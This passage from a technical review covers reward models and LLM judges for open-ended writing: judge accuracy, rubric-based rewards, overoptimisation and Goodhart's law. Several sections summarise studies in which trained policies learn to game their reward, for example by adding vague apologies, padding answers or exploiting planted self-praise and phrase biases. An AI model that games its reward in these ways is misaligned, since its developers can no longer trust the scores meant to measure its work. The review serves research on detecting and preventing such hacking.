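A judge that is right 68.3% of the time can still be useful. If its errors were random, about 37% of the training signal would remain (2 × 0.683 − 1), compared with 8% for the scalar model. Li and colleagues used their judge to train a 72-billion-parameter story writer. Human evaluators preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and Gemini's in 25.4%, with the rest tied. They also preferred its stories to those of a version trained the same way with the scalar model 62.7% of the time.

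### Newer judges

Judging creative writing remains difficult for more recent language models. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested eight judges on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, with and without written criteria. Average accuracy was 57.8%. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7% without criteria and 57.2% with them.

Part of the problem is that the order of the texts affects judges' choices. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order, Kimi-K2.6 chose a different text on 10.6% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46.0% and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7%. The researchers averaged the two orders, so a judge got half a point for each pair on which its choice changed. GPT-5.2's results imply that even on pairs where its choice stayed the same, it agreed with the annotators only about 55% of the time.

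The word "creative" may itself make judges less reliable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared judges before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When asked which story was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that both raw models passed. On scrambled text, some trained judges kept choosing the same position.

Testing on pairs is also incomplete, since a reward model may have to rank dozens of responses during training. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) therefore tests how well reward models rank several texts by how closely they meet specific writing requirements. On pairs, *UniCreative* reports 80.7% for a generative model that first writes criteria for the prompt. Its comparison figures, 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78% for scalar models, match LitBench's, so this is probably a modest improvement on the same test.

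### Accuracy and safety in training

A better score on such a test doesn't guarantee a better reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on LitBench stories and used it as the gold reward. They then trained smaller judges to predict its verdicts. Some reasoned before answering and were trained by reinforcement learning, while others gave only an answer and were trained on examples. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of stories.

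Each judge then supplied the reward for training a policy to write stories, and the gold reward rated the results. The answer-only judge was less accurate, but its policy reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3% between two versions, but the earlier version produced the better policy.

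These results depend on the gold reward, which was an answer-only model from the same family as the judges and may have favoured similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger model to compare the best stories, it picked those from the answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show which kind of judge led to better stories. The gold reward also missed an obvious fault in one setting, where 94% of the stories from the highest-rated answer-only policy began with the same line.

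More accurate judges do sometimes train better policies. In *EnGRICH*, a judge trained with the paper's method averaged 70.3% accuracy on seven benchmarks, while one rewarded only for correct verdicts averaged 67.4%. A policy that initially scored 84.8% on a test of instruction-following scored 87.1% after training with the more accurate judge. Training with the other judge made it slightly worse, at 83.7%. Those runs lasted only 100 steps. Raychev and colleagues tracked their policies for about 460 steps, which gave the policies more time to exploit a judge's errors.

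A test on fixed pairs counts every error equally, but optimisation favours the responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose one letter in a thousand contains a phrase that the reward model scores above everything else, regardless of the letter's quality. About 0.2% of random pairs include such a letter, and if the model is wrong on half of these, the phrase lowers its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But a developer who generates 1,000 drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one (best-of-n) will end up with a letter containing the phrase 63% of the time. If the phrase were equally common in LitBench's stories, about five of the 2,480 pairs would include it, but none would if only language models used it, because people wrote all of those stories.

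## Rubrics that break quality into separate checks

If a reward model overrates letters that contain a certain phrase, the developer can't delete that preference directly. Ray could repair the arithmetic checker one rule at a time because anyone could read its rules. Rubrics, the lists of criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one, are an attempt to make rewards for abstract outcomes readable and repairable in the same way. When a bad letter scores well, the developer can see which criteria gave it points.

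The method grew out of more general instructions. In 2022, Anthropic researchers introduced Constitutional AI, which guided training with the same set of principles for every task. A principle such as "be considerate" leaves the judge to decide what that means in a letter to an estranged brother. Two papers from 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, instead gave each prompt its own list of criteria.

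Experts can write these rubrics, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test made of 5,000 medical conversations. That costs too much for a large training set, so language models often write the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that many criteria in such datasets are templates, such as "uses clear language", that recur across prompts. A rubric for a single prompt can therefore still contain the vague general standards that its designers wanted to replace.

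### From verdicts to a score

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI give a general scoring formula. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. The verdict g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion describes the response and 0 otherwise. The score is

R = [Σ w·g (positive weights) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (negative weights)] / Σ |w|

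A response earns points for each desirable item it includes and each fault it avoids, and the score lies between 0 and 1. A short rubric for the letter might work like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the writer wants to be in touch again | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Apologises for something specific | +2 | Not met | 0 |
| Invents an event | −1 | Fault present | 0 |

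The letter scores 3/6. If the policy adds "I'm sorry for everything" and the judge accepts it, even though it doesn't apologize for anything specific, the score rises to 5/6. Removing the invented event would have added only 1/6. With λ at 0.1, the exact solution from the opening section multiplies the odds of the letter with the vague apology, relative to the original letter, by about 28, and those of the letter without the invented event by about 5.

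These three weights allow only seven scores, which means that many different letters tie. The ties help preserve variety, as they did among correct answers to 17 × 24.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions. The four main runs differed only in the subject and in the judge that supplied the reward. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on about 92% in both subjects. The panel took no part in training, and its verdicts served as the gold reward.

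With the weak judge, the proxy reward climbed steeply while the gold reward rose much less and levelled off. To measure the difference, the researchers compared the policy's answers every 25 steps and identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous comparison. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

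| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points when trained on the medical questions with the weak judge.

Because the rate covers only new credits, it can rise because the policy is finding more ways to mislead the judge, or because it has fewer real improvements left to make while the judge makes mistakes as often as before. In either case, further training mostly teaches the policy the wrong thing. Scores on HealthBench, where a different model applied rubrics written by physicians, support this reading. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close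 to that.

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 of the training judges' credits. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. A letter might apologise without proposing a meeting when the criterion asked for both.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if it were there. It might read an apology into "I often think about that Christmas".
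- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting an apology for missing a wedding when the criterion named a funeral.

The grading instructions allowed credit for a criterion only if the response met every part of it. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same.

The panel may make mistakes too. Its members agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of criteria. They scored between 79 and 81 against the verdicts of medical and science experts on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect. Human graders agree with one another about as often on similar tests. But the strong judge scored 80, about the same as the panel, and the weak judge was not far behind, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Experts might therefore have agreed with the weak judge on some of the credits that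 the panel rejected.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had the policy write responses, and measured how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's scores peaked at or near the end of every run, so they gave no useful signal to stop training with the weak judge.

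In the same procedure, the model scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics before training when it could read them and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without access to the rubrics above 0.38. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, so much of the score probably reflects whether it guessed which points the rubrics included.

### High marks for a worse answer

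A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a poor answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final policy from the strong-judge medical run with the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7, again without the rubric:

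| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The overall rating fell less with a stronger training judge, but it still fell. In a comparison across all four runs, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

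The proposed cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that check whether something is present, including 49.4% for specific statements such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy. Only 8.6% went to correctness or avoiding faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

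Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a rubric's writer can list what an answer should include but can't list every way it might mislead or ramble. Cheng claims that prohibitions are easier to specify than preferences. Despite the apparent conflict, both can be right, because a single prohibition may be easy to write and check even though a complete list is impossible.

The evidence for this cause is correlational. Nobody reran the training with more weight on faults, and each setting had only one training run. The result was also influenced by the instructions for judging without a rubric, which required the panel to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter and fully accurate one. The factual correctness scale was based on the number of errors, so one or two false claims earned a 5 and three or four earned a 3. A longer answer can therefore get a lower mark even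 if the same proportion of its claims are false.

That may be most of what happened. As answers satisfied more presence criteria, they contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient who reads the longer answer still sees more errors and has to find the useful advice among them.

The pattern was weaker on HealthBench prompts. Leaving out ties, the panel without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of them, compared with 82% of the medical prompts from the main experiment. A likely reason is that answers to HealthBench prompts grew only 1.7 times longer. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence. But the policy had trained on other rubrics and these judges saw none, so that balance can't explain why they preferred the original model less often.

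### Planting a bias in the judge

An ordinary LLM judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment that adds one known bias at a time. One judge scores the response normally, and another checks for a planted feature. The policy's reward is the normal score plus 0.5 if the feature is present. Researchers can then see exactly when the reward and the normal score diverge.

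They tried four features: particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the response itself and a fixed format. They tested each on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for healthcare, for a total of eight training runs of Qwen3-4B. Reward hacking appeared in six. Blessing phrases never became common on the instruction-following prompts, and the fixed format never became common on the healthcare prompts, perhaps because the policy rarely produced them there by chance.

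Hacking began between step 68 and step 478 in the six cases. On the instruction-following prompts, the policy exploited particular words from step 116, the format from step 301 and self-praise from step 478. Hacking tended to start earlier when the feature had been more common in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps, probably because training on the normal score then makes the feature more common before the policy has found the bonus. How fast hacking spread depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When asked, Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time, and the format was the only feature that spread slowly.

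The damage also varied. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. With the bias towards particular words, it scored 44.4, which was still higher than before training. With the bias towards self-praise, it scored only 36.1. A bonus of 0.5 is large, because Wang and colleagues counted any normal score above 0.5 as success. Natural biases may be smaller and take longer to find.

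### Moving the target

One remedy is to remove a random part of the rubric at each training step, as *Rubric Dropout* does, always leaving at least three criteria. If half the criteria are dropped each time, a policy that opens every answer with a tidy list to satisfy "well-organized" earns points for it at only about half the steps. All the responses in a group face the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

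Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to supply the gold reward on separate tests. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score in science was 57.4 with half the criteria dropped and 50.4 with none dropped. In medicine, the scores were 30.1 and 28.2. Dropping half the criteria did not help the smallest model in medicine.

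Dropout mostly slowed the decline, as PAR did for reward models. The medical score peaked at 31.5 with half the criteria dropped and at 31.2 without dropout. In science, every 8-billion-parameter run fell at least 16 points from its peak. This is expected, because dropout leaves the average direction of the updates almost unchanged and adds noise to updates that depend on a single criterion. It also can't supply a criterion missing from the rubric.

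Randomly removing criteria works less well when some are near-copies of each other. If three criteria all reward tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together. This raised the gold score further at the same dropout rate.

Another approach is to update the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this by comparing pairs of responses. The reasoning is that a rubric written beforehand can't anticipate habits that a policy develops later. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this approach as a next step for the problem they found, but they didn't test it. A changing rubric is less clear than a fixed one, since the same response may earn different scores in week one and week two.

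### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before any policy can exploit them. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model. An attacker model then tries to write a response that earns full marks but has a serious defect. For example, if the question is about the capital of France, a rubric that checks only the city's name gives full marks to an answer that puts Paris in Asia. If an independent quality judge confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

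The researchers tested the rubrics by how often they gave the better of two responses a higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, RubricArmor reached 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for rubrics without repair and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response, accuracy fell to 71.7%. On one set of tests, rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the repairs mostly made existing criteria more exact.

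How much repairing the rubrics helped in training depended on the model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares responses to instructions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.6% before training. It reached 18.2% after training with unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% with repaired ones. The stronger Qwen3-4B reached 41.7% with unrepaired rubrics and 42.4% with repaired ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect, because it rests on gains that remain after adjusting for length and style.

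RubricArmor keeps the main advantage of a rubric, which is that people can inspect the final list of criteria. However, it relies on a quality judge to recognise bad responses that the rubric misses. The judge can easily spot a mistake in geography, but to spot a letter that meets every criterion and still sounds insincere, it needs the same overall judgement that the rubric was meant to avoid.

### A critic that looks for the worst fault

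A weighted average lets strengths make up for faults, as when the letter with an invented event scored 5/6. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines success as meeting every possible criterion. A response succeeds if it passes the criterion on which it does worst, so the task is to find that criterion. *RLAC* trains a second model, the critic, to propose one likely failure in each response, and an outside validator checks whether the failure is real. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and the policy gets the reverse.

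For biographies, the validator checked claims against Wikipedia. Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were 65.3% accurate before training and 88.9% afterwards, slightly better than the 86.7% from a method that checked every claim. The critic's method needed about 77,000 checks instead of 439,000. For programming, the critic proposed test cases, and policies trained this way scored about one point higher on average than those trained on a fixed set of tests.

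The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it, a smaller policy wrote biographies that were slightly more accurate (82.5%, compared with 81.7% with a learning critic) but contained fewer correct facts (17.8 instead of 21.6), because the policy had learned to avoid objections by making fewer claims. In programming, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy learned to avoid the kinds of failure that the critic tested for.

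The validator is essential too. When random verdicts replaced its verdicts, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to story writing but didn't test it there. A critic could object that a letter sounds cold, but a validator couldn't confirm this with an encyclopedia or a test program. If another language model acts as the validator, the policy can learn to exploit that model.

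### Mixing checks with judgement

Creative requests often combine requirements that a judge can check with qualities that are a matter of taste. For example, someone may want a moving slogan of at most 15 words. A reward model for writing may score a better slogan higher even if it is too long, and a fixed bonus for obeying the limit may be too small to change the ranking.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, calculate a new penalty for each group of responses. A reward model scores the writing, and a language model checks whether each response meets all the constraints. Suppose three slogans score 7, 8 and 4, and the one with 8 is too long. The penalty must be large enough to put every slogan that breaks a rule at least a margin γ below the group's new average:

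δ = (n · r_max + n · γ − Σr) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of responses, k is the number that break a rule, r_max is the highest score among the rule-breaking responses, and Σr is the sum of all the original scores. With γ at 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The long slogan's score drops to 4, the average drops to 5, and only the slogan that scored 7 becomes more likely.

For Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers compared this with simpler rewards:

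| Reward | Writing quality (out of 10) | Complex instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 74.8% |
| Writing model only | 7.05 | 68.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 83.9% |
| Simple average of both | 7.13 | 73.9% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% |

Part of RLMR's gain came from discarding groups of responses that were of little use for training, such as those in which every response broke a rule. Without this filter, the writing score was 7.34, slightly above the simple average's 7.13. Liao and colleagues also report a 72.75% win rate in comparisons by human experts.

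RLMR uses separate, inspectable checks only for requirements that suit them. It scores literary quality with a single number from a reward model, which comes without an explanation and inherits the model's errors. Treating one broken rule as complete failure is sensible for a word limit, but would be harsh for a requirement open to interpretation, such as keeping the tone light.

### Learning from a reference answer

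Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, derive the checks from good answers to the same prompt. A language model lists the key points of a reference answer and picks short keywords for each. During training, a program looks for those keywords in the policy's response. The score for each key point is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, divided by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more. If the reference has "sorry", "funeral" and "visit", and the response has only "sorry" and "visit", the score is 2/3. The program also runs small style checks, such as for length and formatting, and averages the keyword and style scores.

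No language model judges responses during training, so the checks add less than 1% to the computation needed with random rewards. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 31.1 on five tests of open-ended instructions when trained with the checks, compared with 28.8 with a reward model and 28.3 with an LLM judge using checklists. Training it only to imitate reference answers, with ten times as many of them, gave 30.5, so much of the benefit may come from having good answers to learn from.

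This is the closest of these methods to a task-specific reward, because a person can read and rerun every check, but it measures quality much more narrowly. A string of the right keywords in the right order earns full marks for content even if it makes no sense. A fine letter that reconciles the brothers through a shared joke may score badly because the reference letter used an apology. Jiang and colleagues use three references and take the best match for each point, which allows for a few more approaches. They report that the method preserves variety in the policy's outputs, but the reward still favours responses that resemble one of the references.

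### Turning writing into multiple choice

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) spend most of training rewarding the policy for picking the preferred of two existing responses, rather than scoring responses it writes. Developers train generative reward models in the same way, but here the aim is to make the policy a better writer.

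A program can check the choice exactly, but the "right" answer is still somebody's preference, and the check doesn't cover the policy's own writing. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on these questions, the policy's responses stayed very short. They had to add a few ordinary prompts and score the responses with a reward model, weighted at 0.1.

With that addition, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.8 on seven open-ended tests, compared with 37.5 with the reward model alone. Its score on a creative-writing test was 75.7 instead of 69.5. Learning to compare texts may help some models write, although the multiple-choice run also used about 20,000 preference judgements that the other run didn't have. Training on those judgements alone, with DPO, gave an average of only 33.8. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length before answering, the average was only 0.5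 points higher than with the reward model alone, and the score on the same creative-writing test fell slightly, from 57.7 to 57.4.

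## Overoptimisation: when more reward means worse answers

In several of the training runs described so far, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. Overoptimisation is the stage after the gold reward starts to fall. If quality is still rising, but more slowly than the proxy reward, the proxy reward may just be noisy, and further optimisation still improves the answers.

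### What noise alone does

Let X be the true quality of a letter and Z the error in its score, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Suppose both follow normal distributions and the error is independent of the quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a letter whose proxy reward is u:

E[X | X + Z = u] = E[X] + (u − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

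The formula follows from a standard fact about normal variables. The best prediction of one from another is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the one we observe. Because X and Z are independent, the covariance of X and X + Z is Var(X), and the variance of X + Z is Var(X) + Var(Z).

The slope is positive however large the noise is. Suppose quality and error both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that the slope is ½. The letter with the highest proxy reward out of 16 then has an expected proxy reward of 2.50 and an expected quality of 1.25. With 1,000 letters, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The proxy overestimates the quality of the chosen letter by nearly twice as much as it did with 16, but that letter is still better on average.

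Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for noise of any shape within a narrow enough range. A measured fall in quality therefore suggests a cause other than this kind of noise.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The noise described above is an example of the regressional form. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team chosen by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will usually be less good than their height suggests.

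In the extremal form, optimisation produces responses unlike any that the measure was fitted to. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model whose training data contain only answers that improve with length, so it learns to reward length even far beyond the point where it helps. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

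The causal form arises when the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Informative answers, for example, tend to be both longer and better. A policy that makes its answers longer without making them more informative earns more reward, but its answers don't improve.

As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, the adversarial form requires someone to try to game the measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and so improve their ratings. Gao and colleagues didn't think the models in their experiments were capable of such strategies, and warned that their results might not apply to models that were.

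### The first measured curves

Researchers had often noticed overoptimisation before 2022, but measuring it takes more human judgements than most could afford. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, it labelled the one it scored higher as the better response. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and used them as proxy rewards for a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

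The researchers optimised the policy by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. A larger a means faster improvement, and a larger b means an earlier and steeper decline.

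Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.8 and b is 0.2. The best-of-n gain is then 0.8d − 0.2d², which peaks where 0.8 − 0.4d = 0, at d = 2. The KL divergence there is 4, and solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives an n of about 147.

| Responses drawn (n) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
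| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The curve is flat near the top, so a developer who stops at 16 samples still gets 90% of the best possible gain. Drawing 60,000 samples, about 400 times as many as at the peak, loses a third of the gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the reward falls more gradually. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

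For both methods, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the results, but showing a model the same ones four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

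Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-n did for the same change in quality. KL divergence, which measures this distance, is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. The methods looked more alike at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline, and so most of b, to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart appears early in the curve, where the gold reward already rises more slowly than the proxy.

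One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the decline. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris, and had a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34.

### Penalties, stopping early and new comparisons

The usual protection against overoptimisation is the KL penalty from the opening section. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, λ, every run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. A larger λ only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the curve, which had the same effect as stopping the run there. At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO's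 limit on the size of each update restrained even the runs with no KL penalty (λ = 0).

Stopping training early avoids the decline in quality, but choosing when to stop requires a measure of quality other than the proxy reward, such as human judgements of a few hundred responses from each stage of training.

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and the constants stay the same. Each round then gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain

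d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The new data therefore add b·d·log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This benefit depends on b, and the new data don't reduce the ordinary noise that makes the early gains smaller than they appear. The estimate also assumes that distances add up across rounds, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it with repeated rounds.

### What more comparisons buy

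Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Under this law, the attainable gain grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy.

Their theory starts from a very simple model. Every possible response has a true quality, which comes independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p, and the reference policy chooses among the relevant ones without knowing their quality. Then no method of learning from the comparisons can beat this bound:

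gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, it uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Let f be t times the difference between a response's quality and the mean, where t is any positive number. Since quality is normal under the reference policy, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

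gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected quality is the mean. The best possible choice is therefore the best of the 2pM relevant responses. If quality is normally distributed, that response exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

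Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and pM are large.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the bound slowly. If p is 0.01 and the developer allows as much KL divergence as the data can support, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the bound by 80%, but going on to a billion raises it by only another 30%. If K is already the smaller of the two terms, more comparisons don't raise the bound at all.

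The paper recommends setting the KL budget near log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and the same p, that is about 8, or best-of-n with n around 8,000. Nobody can measure p for a real task, so the advice is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. If the data doubles, the budget can be raised by log 2 ≈ 0.69, which means roughly doubling n.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

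A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy don't show which of the two logarithmic laws is right. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range, where √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. When the labels had no noise, √(log M) fit the larger proxies better. Either law implies steeply diminishing returns, but the researchers have not yet tested their law with human preferences or by training a policy.

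The theory also does not explain why quality declines. In the simple model, the ideal proxy is the expected quality of each response given the data, and optimising it harder never lowers expected quality, although the gain levels off. For quality to fall, the reward model must be overconfident about responses on which it has little data. Real reward models can also generalise from one letter to similar ones, which the simple model rules out by assuming that their qualities are independent.

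### Rare errors of enormous size

A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

Suppose a response from the reference policy has a 1/t³ chance of getting a proxy reward above t. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises the average reward by at least 1 at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If it instead writes responses that score above a million, one time in a million, the average reward still rises by at least 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average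 reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy. If true quality doesn't also have a heavy tail, the average quality of such a policy's responses can improve only slightly.

With a light tail this doesn't work. If the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), raising the average by 1 in this way requires a KL divergence of about 1, however large t is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as λ shrinks.

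They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a language model. The scores mostly looked normal, although one set was ambiguous. A search for extreme inputs to one of the models also found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text one time in a hundred would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. Rarer or better hidden extremes could still exist. A bounded reward such as PAR rules out heavy tails.

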